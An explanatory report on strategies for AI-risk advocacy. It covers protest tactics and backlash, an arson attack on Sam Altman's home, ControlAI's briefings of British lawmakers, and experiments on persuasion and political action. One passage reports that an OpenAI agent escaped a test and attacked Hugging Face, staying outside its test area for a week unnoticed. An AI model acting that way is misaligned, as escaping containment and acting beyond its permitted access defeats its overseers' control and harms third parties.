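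Kenward and Brick conclude that the protest probably caused some of the rise in concern, but two of their results make that less certain. None of the three news items raised concern in the experiment, and in the survey, concern rose no more among people who had newly heard of Extinction Rebellion than among those who still hadn't. Other events that month could also explain the rise, since Greta Thunberg visited London and the BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary on climate change. Extinction Rebellion commissioned the data, and Kenward was a member, although the group published the data for others to check. The evidence that the protest made the group famous is much stronger than the evidence that it changed what people thought about the climate.

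### The activist's dilemma

Extreme protests attract more attention, but people tend to see them as immoral or unreasonable, feel less in common with the protesters and support them less. In 2020 the psychologist Matthew Feinberg and his colleagues called this problem the "activist's dilemma", and the British studies also show it.

When a protest reaches a large audience, even a small effect on opinion can gain or lose many supporters. To use invented numbers, if 100,000 people read about a peaceful march and it wins over 2% of them, the movement gains 2,000 supporters. If 10 million people read about a motorway blockade, the movement gains 100,000 supporters if it wins over 1% of them and loses as many if it puts off 1%. Campaigners therefore need to know whether the effect is positive or negative, but it may be too small for an ordinary survey to detect.

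Studies disagree about whether disruptive protests reduce support for a movement's policies as well as for its activists. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure lowered support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for measures such as a carbon tax, and that more extreme actions did more harm. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which people disliked activists who blockaded and spray-painted property but didn't turn against climate action. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* reports no fall in support for climate policies across three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, taken before, during and near the end of protests by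 the climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil in spring 2022.

Most of these results suggest that disruptive protest hurts the activists' reputation more than their cause. That may be acceptable to a group that exists only to draw attention, but it is a bigger problem for PauseAI, which needs ordinary people to join.

### Whether radicals help moderates

If the public dislikes a movement's radicals, its moderates may benefit from the comparison. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. People who also read about a radical faction supported the moderates more, although the description of the moderates was the same. The increase came from the radicals' tactics rather than their goals, because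 the moderates seemed less radical next to people who destroy property.

Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, notes that these descriptions were neutral, whereas real news coverage often judges the activists. The moderates' advantage might disappear if a newspaper treats both groups as the same nuisance.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory by surveying 1,415 people before and after a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older and more moderate group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), published by Climate Emergency Fund, which funds disruptive groups. The study had no comparison group that the protests couldn't have reached, so other news may have contributed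 to the rise. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* looked for the same effect and didn't find it.

Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021, suggests how a radical flank could affect policy. The public disliked its tactics, and the group itself said its protests had failed. But the Social Change Lab, the organisation behind the British petition trial, credits it with making home insulation a much more prominent issue, and says moderate groups then used that attention to win policy changes.

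### Why AI may be different

Climate protesters who block a road can rely on a slogan because drivers already know what they are worried about, and in Britain most drivers share the worry to some degree. A "Stop AI" banner might make drivers think of lost jobs, electricity bills or annoying chatbots. To raise the risk of extinction, the protesters would have to explain superintelligence, which is hard to do in a traffic jam. In The Argument's poll, only 27% of American voters thought extinction from AI likely.

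Kenward and Brick also review earlier research that supports caution. Environmental protest in the United States was most closely linked to new laws when the public already held favourable views. People also tolerate extreme protest more when legitimate routes to change seem to have failed. Climate activists can cite decades of missed targets, but legislators have only just begun to consider bills on advanced AI, so a blockade may look premature.

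The radical flank effect also depends on moderates the public can recognise. About half of Britons supported Friends of the Earth before the protests that Ostarek studied. Few could name a moderate group working on AI risk, and even PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law, asks for a worldwide halt. People who hear about an AI blockade may therefore have no milder organisation to compare it with.

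Other differences favour AI protesters. Awareness of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 50%, which shows how much recognition an unfamiliar group can gain. AI protesters can also choose a demand that more people share than concern about extinction. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so a march to slow it down would express a common opinion. And activists can obstruct an AI company's entrance without delaying other commuters. But the protests so far have been small and almost entirely lawful, so they offer little evidence about the effects of disruption.

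### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that a judge had scheduled a preliminary hearing and that new details had emerged about his mental health.

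PauseAI condemned the attack and all intimidation and harassment, adding that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for". It had taken the same position in late 2025, when OpenAI locked down its offices over a threat allegedly made by a member of another group, Stop AI, which also condemned violence at the time.

People who blame extinction rhetoric argue that someone who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone may decide that killing an executive is the lesser evil. Transformer takes a version of this view, suggesting that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn fear into political action. It also gives the main counterargument, that climate activists have described an existential threat for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

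One case can't settle the dispute. The suspect's writing shows that he had encountered the arguments about extinction, but it doesn't show that they caused the attack, and his mental health may have mattered more. Still, the rarity of such attacks is only partly reassuring. If a message reaches 100 million people and moves one in ten million to violence, it produces ten attackers. The same arithmetic applies to any frightening message about politics or public health, so it is more a reason to word warnings carefully than to keep quiet about a real danger. Violence would also fail to prevent extinction, since an injured executive's company and its rivals would carry on.

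Advocates can warn that AI may kill everyone without suggesting violence, and can follow the warning with something lawful to do. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement, but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the work shut down.

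Transformer describes gleeful comments on Reddit and Instagram about the attack but cites no poll, and people who post jokes about a petrol bomb are a poor sample of the public. PauseAI also cannot count on looking better by comparison. Simpson and colleagues told their participants which faction had done what, whereas a newspaper reader who learns that the suspect used PauseAI's chat server may not see two factions.

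## The case against seeking mass attention

The attack on Altman's home is an extreme case, but people who worry about extinction have argued for years about more ordinary ways publicity could do harm. Speakers who sound odd may put listeners off the subject, and people may stop heeding warnings if no disaster follows. Talk of AI's enormous power may also help companies sell it or tempt ambitious people to build it. Anyone convinced by these arguments has a reason to talk directly to decision-makers rather than to the public.

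### Speakers who put listeners off

*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (multifoliaterose, 2010), a LessWrong post, describes how a warning can backfire by damaging the speaker's credibility. A listener who hears a claim she can't believe thinks less of any cause she connects with the speaker. She may end up less willing to consider existential risk than if the speaker had kept quiet, even if the claim is true. Her friends may then avoid the subject for fear of looking foolish.

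The main example was Yudkowsky, who had said that if a meteorite killed him, one colleague's job would be to recognise "another Eliezer Yudkowsky" who could take over his project. This sounded to multifoliaterose like a claim to be doing more important work than almost anyone alive. Multifoliaterose urged donors to withhold money from Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), until its staff were more careful about what they said.

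The evidence was one graduate student's impression that most clever acquaintances who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. In a long reply to the post, one commenter agreed that the forum kept setting off "red flags", but had also come to think, partly because of Yudkowsky's writing, that such risks deserved much more attention. In 2014 multifoliaterose added a note withdrawing part of the charge, but not the general claim about how listeners react. Multifoliaterose wrote that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute, that the concerns were legitimate but less important than they had seemed, and that the criticisms no longer applied to MIRI.

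Defenders of publicity can reply that the cause no longer depends on a few unusual speakers. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes her work as a policy adviser at ControlAI, the British campaign group. She doesn't expect politicians to take her word that AI could cause extinction, so she shows them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the list of scientists and chief executives who signed it. People warned her group that no lawmaker would support a statement worded so strongly, but more than 100 have now done so.

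Johanna's experiment also suggests that a message can lose credibility and still have an effect, because her frightening article raised concern even though readers found it less credible. But her participants had agreed to read about AI, and an experiment like that can't detect the people the 2010 argument is about, who hear one strange claim and never return to the subject.

### Warnings that come too early

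In 2023, after the open letters and Hinton's departure from Google, some people who shared the concern thought the warnings had succeeded too soon. In their scenario, dangerous systems were still more than ten years away. By 2028 the public would have seen useful products and some familiar harms, but nothing close to extinction, and the politicians who had spoken up would look silly. The danger would then arrive when people had stopped listening. Something similar happened to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on population and resources, which critics came to treat as a failed prophecy even though its main scenario put the collapse in the twenty-first century.

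A sound warning can still look wrong in hindsight. If Hubinger is right to worry, and AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone within a decade, there is still an 80% chance that it won't, in which case many people will conclude that he was wrong.

Evidence from storms is mixed on how much harm false alarms do. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in areas with a history of false warnings. But in 1998 the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that an unnecessary hurricane evacuation had little effect on whether people in the Carolinas left home for the next storm. People learn about storms by living through many of them, but they can't gain that kind of experience with extinction.

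The events of 2026 have made the warnings of 2023 look less like a false alarm. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes two of these events. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release, and an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, reportedly spending a week outside its test area before OpenAI noticed. YouGov's surveys since 2023 show no sign yet that the public has tired of the subject.

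Officials have been harder to impress. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, describes meetings with ministers' advisers after the Mythos announcement. The advisers had become more interested in cybersecurity, but their interest did not extend beyond it, and some asked whether it was all "just hype". None of the year's incidents came close to killing everyone, so sceptics can still say that the central prediction has not come true.

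Advocates also increase the risk of a false alarm when they attach dates to their warnings. Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, opponents will quote him, and few of them will mention that he said "could". Advocates can reduce this risk by saying that nobody knows the date. The CeSIA post also suggests publishing specific predictions about what AI systems will do, so that advocates gain some credibility when a prediction comes true.

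Staying silent is also risky, though. If dangerous systems arrive within five years, a movement that waited for better evidence will have no time left to use it. If they take twenty, AI will probably keep doing striking things in the meantime, so people may not dismiss the early warnings as a false alarm. But people who enjoy those striking things may see no harm in them.

### Danger as a selling point

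Coxon insisted that his warning was no marketing stunt. Serazio (2026) replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product. Serazio, who chairs the communication department at Boston College, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering share sales that could value them at a trillion dollars. Investors need to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful to accept such prices, and a warning that it could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful.

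Critics of AI hype made a similar complaint before Coxon resigned. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology but describes the results as terrible instead of wonderful. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise both exaggerate what AI products can do.

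A warning that AI might kill everyone can encourage investment, because investors may act on the claim that AI is powerful and mostly disregard the claim that it is dangerous. Suppose an investor believes that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone. If that happens, it won't matter whether she owned shares, and buying them barely changes the odds. She therefore plans for the other 95%, in which a technology that frightens its own makers could earn a fortune.

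Evidence that warnings attract investors is harder to find than the argument suggests. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, which brought it worldwide press coverage. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July, but it also wanted a large customer for its cloud computing business, so the timing proves little. Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars have flowed into AI since the open letter of March 2023. The warnings evidently did not scare investors away, but ChatGPT's popularity is enough to explain the investment.

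Two findings suggest that fear doesn't help sell AI to ordinary users, though neither is a measure of sales. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes that included efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. If companies thought fear sold subscriptions, they would presumably use it in their advertisements. Hou and colleagues found that reading a "Doomsday" packet made people think worse of AI, which is the opposite of what an advertiser wants.

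García Martínez reports that some British lawmakers privately raise the same suspicion, that chief executives exaggerate AI's power to attract money. She calls this a fair concern, but answers that scientists such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio give the same warning, as do employees who gave up valuable shares to speak. This is a good answer to the charge of insincerity, but not to Serazio, who accepts that the fear may be genuine. Campaigners can do more about his objection by choosing their examples carefully. Stories about a machine of godlike intelligence make the company look like a good investment, so campaigners could instead tell stories that make it look careless, such as one about an agent that got loose for a week without its makers noticing.

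### How warnings helped to start OpenAI

The most serious criticism of early publicity about AI risk is that it led to the founding of the companies people now fear. The evidence is unusually good for OpenAI because its founders wrote down their reasons.

In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his followers on Twitter. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended the same book. That May he emailed Musk to say that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed an AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. The two men and several colleagues announced OpenAI in December.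 The email became public years later, when Musk sued the company.

In February 2023 Altman also credited Yudkowsky, writing on Twitter that he had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had helped DeepMind find funding. He was partly teasing, since Yudkowsky had spent years trying to prevent what Altman was doing. Former OpenAI employees who wanted to put more weight on safety founded Anthropic in 2021, so warnings about AI played some part in the origins of three leading companies.

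It is less certain that AI would be much further behind if everyone had kept quiet. Google had bought DeepMind by early 2014, and universities and several large companies were quickly improving the methods behind modern AI. Someone else might have built a popular chatbot a year or two later. But OpenAI's release of ChatGPT pushed its rivals to hurry, and if every year of preparation counts, even a short delay would have been valuable.

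Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, blames warnings that come without a proposal. As the CeSIA post summarises his view, people who become alarmed and have nothing useful to do may turn to racing or founding new laboratories. Altman's email fits this well, because he had considered stopping AI and seen no way to do it. The post replies that advocates now have plenty of concrete requests to make, such as enforcing the European Union's rules for advanced models.

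The OpenAI story is a weak argument against mass attention in particular. The early warnings reached a small number of rich and technically minded people, whereas most members of the public couldn't respond to such a warning by starting an AI company. Ministers and generals, like Musk and Altman, have the means to speed up AI development. They may remember that AI is powerful, forget that it is hard to control, and try to develop it for their own country. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads ControlAI's parliamentary campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and also "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". She may have safe and limited systems in mind, but a government that funds advanced AI research can't be sure where it will lead. Acceleration is therefore a bigger worry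 for those who lobby the powerful than for those who address the public.

### Briefing lawmakers one by one

ControlAI has tested briefing lawmakers directly more thoroughly than anyone else in Britain. It began briefing members of the UK's parliaments in late 2024. It had no contacts among them, so it mostly wrote to them cold and then followed up. García Martínez found that 80% to 85% of the lawmakers she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". One lawmaker assumed that a company's board would step in if the company was building something unacceptably dangerous.

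By May 2025 about one in three of the lawmakers she met had agreed to support the group's campaign statement. The share later rose to about half, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* by lgonza and a colleague. Both belong to a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they disclose. They counted 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, 93 in the House of Commons or the House of Lords and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff members did most of the work. The conversion rate covers only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more open to the subject than those who never replied.

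ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*, now lists more than 125 supporters in the UK and more than 30 in Canada, with over 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries. In early 2026, García Martínez wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that support had started to spread on its own once 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, because they introduced their colleagues. But the published totals don't show growth speeding up. The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, after about a year, and added at most 25 in the next five months. The easiest recruits may have signed first, or the staff may have turned to other work.

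The supporters in each country agreed to different things.

| Document | Lawmakers | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| UK campaign statement | More than 125 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems |
| Canadian campaign statement | More than 30 | An international regime to prohibit superintelligence |
| Letter to the UK prime minister, September 2026 | More than 70 | Support for a bill to ban superintelligence, and an international agreement |

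The four-sentence British statement, in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It praises specialised AI for helping growth and public services, but says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation. A lawmaker who privately thought extinction very unlikely could still sign it, since it only reports what others have said about that risk. The request was also fairly easy for Labour members to accept because their party's manifesto had promised such regulation. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that more than a year later the government had not introduced a bill.

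The signatories of the September 2026 letter asked for much more. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They wanted the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill that ControlAI had drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced three days earlier. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Some lawmakers who began with a mild statement were evidently willing to go further, which suggests that the briefings achieved more than polite signatures.

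### Conversations that never took place

The CeSIA post makes the general case for this kind of work. It estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI, and gives this as the main reason they aren't worried. If so, advocates could make progress by asking for more meetings, without changing voters' minds.

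The estimate comes from personal experience in European and international institutions, and the author runs an organisation that would benefit if donors believed it. The post offers some supporting evidence. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, about a third contained the word "cyber", and 15 contained "superintelligence". Counting exact words misses people who describe the same idea in other words, and according to an update to the post, about 7% of submissions raised loss of control in some form. Fewer than 1% described it as a threat to humanity's existence. By the post's count, 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches humans at most tasks.

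A policymaker who has never mentioned extinction may also have heard the argument and rejected it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, reported after a 2026 summit in Delhi that many officials knew about such forecasts and dismissed them, partly because they associated the forecasts with American power. The post suggests that advocates who are independent of American companies might get a better hearing. That is reasonable, but it implies that who talks to policymakers matters more than how many conversations take place.

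The post also warns that a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, because people change their minds only after hearing the same thing from several independent sources. ControlAI's results look more encouraging, since about half of the lawmakers it meets sign a statement. These can both be true, because signing takes a minute, whereas a minister who acts on the risk has to give up time and political support that other causes also want.

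### Whether persuaded lawmakers act

ControlAI's supporters secured two debates in the House of Lords, and in March 2026 eleven MPs co-sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems in an emergency. But the government said in September that Sobel's bill was not the right approach. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual members very rarely become law without the government's support. Only about 46 of the 650 MPs had signed the milder statement by May.

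Ministers decide what the government supports, and they hear mostly from the industry. lgonza's assessment found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. ControlAI has mainly persuaded people who can question ministers.

In the United States, Senator Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to do so. Pinsent Masons gives his bill little chance because it conflicts with the policy of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress.

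Governments sometimes act on AI without much pressure from voters. In October 2023, when hardly any Americans named AI as a leading problem, President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. Few voters had asked for the order, so revoking it carried little political risk.

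The British campaigns in lgonza's comparison suggest that MPs' signatures alone don't guarantee legislation. Zero Hour, a climate group, persuaded 192 MPs to back its Climate and Nature Bill, about four times as many as have signed ControlAI's statement, but MPs voted to adjourn the debate on it in January 2025. Friends of the Earth had more success with its Big Ask campaign for a climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The main parties were also competing to look green in those years, so the letters weren't the only reason the Act passed.

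ControlAI acts as though private persuasion needs public support. García Martínez takes opinion polls to her meetings because lawmakers pay more attention to subjects their constituents care about. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) expects governments to act when they are informed and have "public demand" behind them, and reports that constituents sent more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. The group also supplied the text for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that gives Americans a script for calling their representatives about a bill on emergency shutdowns.

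Those messages have been an inefficient way to collect signatures. British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with gaining five to ten supporters, or at least 1,000 emails per supporter. A 45-minute briefing did far better. But García Martínez thinks the emails also made MPs notice the issue and take it more seriously when a colleague raised it, which a count of signatures would not measure.

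## When concern becomes political pressure

Before a constituent's email can influence a lawmaker, its writer has to come across a warning, believe it, still care some weeks later and sit down to write. Most experiments on persuasion test only the second step, belief. Researchers pay people to read or talk about a subject, then ask their opinion a few minutes later. Advocates of every strategy cite such results, so their disputes often depend on whether people will come across the warning in the first place, and whether those who believe it will still care enough to write weeks later.

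### Reaching people outside a survey

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the political scientists Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla compared persuasion in a survey with persuasion in ordinary life, using the same group of people. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), they built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, members of one of those two groups also each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

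One open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. The researchers estimate that, in a vote on the policy, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that many people never encountered the argument. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news and suggested topics for conversation, but 40% still never encountered it, even though they were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week. The argument also had little effect on the people who did encounter it. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise it had over twice as many persuasive conversations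 as other users, but their views changed no more. A covert mention was typically 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Advocates of AI safety argue openly, so this was not a direct test of their campaigns. But a creator who mentions extinction once in a video about something else is closer to the covert chatbot than to the paid conversation. Field experiments on election campaigns have been similarly disappointing. In 2018 Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of them and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. AI may be an easier subject, because fewer people have firm opinions about superintelligence than have party loyalties that keep their vote from changing.

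### How quickly persuasion fades

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, followed people for longer than most researchers do. They randomly assigned 5,198 people to three groups. One group talked to a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, another watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and the third watched an unrelated video. Five weeks later, 3,412 of them answered the questions again. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind before their main experiment, in which a chatbot gave some users a favourable account of social media. The table shows these results alongside the longest follow-up so far, from the British experiments that compared AI systems with debaters and canvassers.

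| Persuader and topic | Effect at first | Later effect | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on social media | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 after three weeks | 60% |
| Chatbot on immigration | 0.363 points on a five-point scale | 0.206 after five weeks | 57% |
| Teacher's video on immigration | 0.349 points on a five-point scale | 0.196 after five weeks | 56% |
| AI systems on British policies | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 after five to ten months | 15% |

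In three quite different cases, about two-fifths of the effect disappeared within roughly a month, and most of it within a year. Nobody has published a similar follow-up for a warning about extinction. The effect might last longer because the warning is more shocking, or fade faster because people are reminded of extinction less often than of immigration.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that also supports work on AI safety, paid for the eight-week experiment. It also paid for the immigration study, when it was called Open Philanthropy. It was interested in whether AI companies could manipulate voters, which gives it no obvious stake in whether safety campaigns work.

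The fading of a persuasive effect matters less when a campaign asks people to act immediately. A signature stays on a petition even if the signer later loses interest, but people persuaded months before a vote may have changed their minds back by then. Repeating the message might help, though Velez and colleagues saw no sign that their effect built up over eight weeks. Their participants saw so little messaging that this result is weak evidence about a campaign people could hardly miss.

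### From opinion to action

Until recently, researchers had little evidence on whether a conversation that changes someone's opinion also makes them act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant talked to an AI system for about seven minutes about either a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, or a neutral topic. To be counted as signing, participants had to go to a separate website, give a name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

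The persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first experiment also gave the organisation 8 pence more from a bonus payment. These are large effects, but the researchers had paid participants for their attention, and signing took only a minute.

The researchers tested 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and eight in the second, and found no correlation between how much a version changed opinions and how much it raised signing. Packing a conversation with facts did well at changing opinions, as in the earlier British experiments, but in the second experiment it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI system combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

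Opinions may still affect what people do. The researchers compared versions of a conversation, not individuals, and with so few versions they could easily have missed a modest link between opinion and action. Their other analysis is more useful to campaigners. It showed that the conversation changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures it produced came mostly from people who already supported it.

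A much larger American experiment suggests that the best message also depends on which action a campaign wants people to take. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages about climate change on 31,324 people, then gave them chances to act. A megastudy tests many messages at once on the same population so that researchers can compare them fairly. Except for the letters, the results in this table are in points on combined scales from 0 to 100.

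| Kind of action | Most effective message | Gain over no message |
|---|---|---|
| Public: joining a newsletter, sharing a video, promising to march or discuss the climate | Acting together works and feels good | 10 points |
| Political: petitions, letters, backing climate-friendly politicians | Acting together works and feels good | 6 points |
| Financial: donating, promising to leave banks that fund fossil fuels | America's natural world is pure and sacred | 6 points |
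| Letter to a representative, taken alone | Protecting the environment is patriotic | From 41% to about 47% |

Most of the leading messages scored too close to their nearest rivals to be told apart, so the table doesn't reliably show which worked best. The success of the message about acting together is more informative than the ranking. Goldwert and colleagues think it worked mainly by convincing people that collective action can achieve something, as Witte's theory of fear appeals would also predict. For AI, this is a reason to prefer stories about campaigns that changed a law to further descriptions of the danger.

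Among people who saw no message, 65% committed to attending a climate march, but only 19% said they had signed a petition, which takes far less effort. This suggests that a promise to act is weak evidence that someone will. The 41% who wrote to a representative did act, since the researchers delivered the letters, but they were already taking a paid survey that gave them a box to type in. The researchers contacted everyone again two weeks later, but only a quarter replied, too few to show whether any effect had lasted.

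### Predicting which message will work

Advocates who disagree about whether to lead with extinction, jobs or children often appeal to experience. In a 2024 study, Broockman and colleagues tested how much experience helps political practitioners, the people who plan and run campaigns, predict which messages persuade. They first measured in large survey experiments how much 172 messages on 21 issues changed opinions, then asked roughly 1,500 practitioners to predict the results. The practitioners did barely better than chance, and not meaningfully better than members of the public once the researchers adjusted for the public's tendency to expect large effects from every message.

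Asking people which messages persuade them is not a reliable substitute for measuring whether their opinions change. Chen and colleagues point out that how persuasive people think a message is rarely matches how much it changes opinions. This weakens the evidence from dial tests and from the American ranking of 18 messages about AI, which both rely on people's own judgement.

A message that does best in one experiment may not do best in the next. Goldwert and colleagues tested a message in which people write to a child they know about what they are doing for the planet, which had done best in an earlier megastudy. Its effect on public action was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although it raised financial support among Democrats more than any other message tested.

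The petition experiments suggest that choosing the wrong strategy may matter less when the aim is to prompt action than when it is to change opinions. Fact-packed conversations, the least effective of the eight strategies, still produced about two-thirds as many extra signatures as the best. A campaign with a fixed budget could therefore gain more from reaching additional sympathisers than from spending months debating the script. It should still run a small randomised test before spending heavily, particularly if it wants to change opinions, because some of the strategies had no detectable effect on them.

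### A worked example

Suppose a campaign gets a million American adults to watch all of a video about AI risk. All the numbers are invented. The video persuades 4% of viewers, 60% of them are still persuaded a month later, and 1% of those still persuaded write to their representative in Congress.

1,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.60 × 0.01 = 240 letters

The House of Representatives has 435 members, so almost half would receive no letter even if each letter went to a different member. Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary campaign methods cost about $100 for each voter persuaded. At that price, persuading the 40,000 people would cost $4 million, or nearly $17,000 per letter.

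| Change to the campaign | Letters |
|---|---|
| None | 240 |
| It reaches two million people | 480 |
| It persuades 8% of viewers | 480 |
| Everyone it persuades is still persuaded after a month | 400 |
| 10% of those still persuaded write | 2,400 |

Because the numbers are multiplied together, doubling any of them doubles the letters, but some can rise further than others. The share still persuaded can't exceed 100%, so perfect persistence adds only 160 letters. Reach can grow almost without limit, but each extra viewer costs money. The share who act has the most room to grow because it starts so low. One way to raise it is to end the video with a link to a letter that viewers can adapt and send.

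The calculation also leaves out viewers who were worried before watching. If they made up 300,000 of the million viewers, and the video prompts 1% of them to write, they send 3,000 letters. That is more than twelve times as many as came from the viewers it persuaded.

In this example, the share of people who act therefore matters most, especially among those already worried. The same is true wherever the already worried greatly outnumber the newly persuaded, as polls suggest they do in the United States. Persuasion would matter more in a country where few people were worried, or if lawmakers paid more attention to polls than to mail from constituents.

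Where the letters go matters too. Spread evenly, the 3,240 letters come to about seven for each member of the House, which an office could easily overlook. If they all came from ten districts, each of those members would receive 324.

### Events and campaigns

Events can change the number of people who are worried faster than any campaign can, and a campaign running at the time may get the credit. The two best-known waves of warnings about AI, in 2023 and 2026, show how hard it is to separate the effects of events from those of campaigns.

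The open letter and the statement on extinction in the spring of 2023 produced little visible response. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, and PauseAI UK's first protest that year drew two people. By April more people were naming AI as a possible cause of extinction, but the spread of ChatGPT could explain that.

The warnings of September 2026 drew a larger response. In a Public First poll the following week, 48% of Americans said that AI was good enough already and development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. About half thought the AI leaders giving the warnings sincerely believed them. Tens of thousands of people also signed up to PauseAI. SmarterArticles, which reports the poll, overlooks them when it concludes that "nothing happened". But that month's rally in San Francisco was tiny, and hardly anyone told Gallup that technology was the country's main problem.

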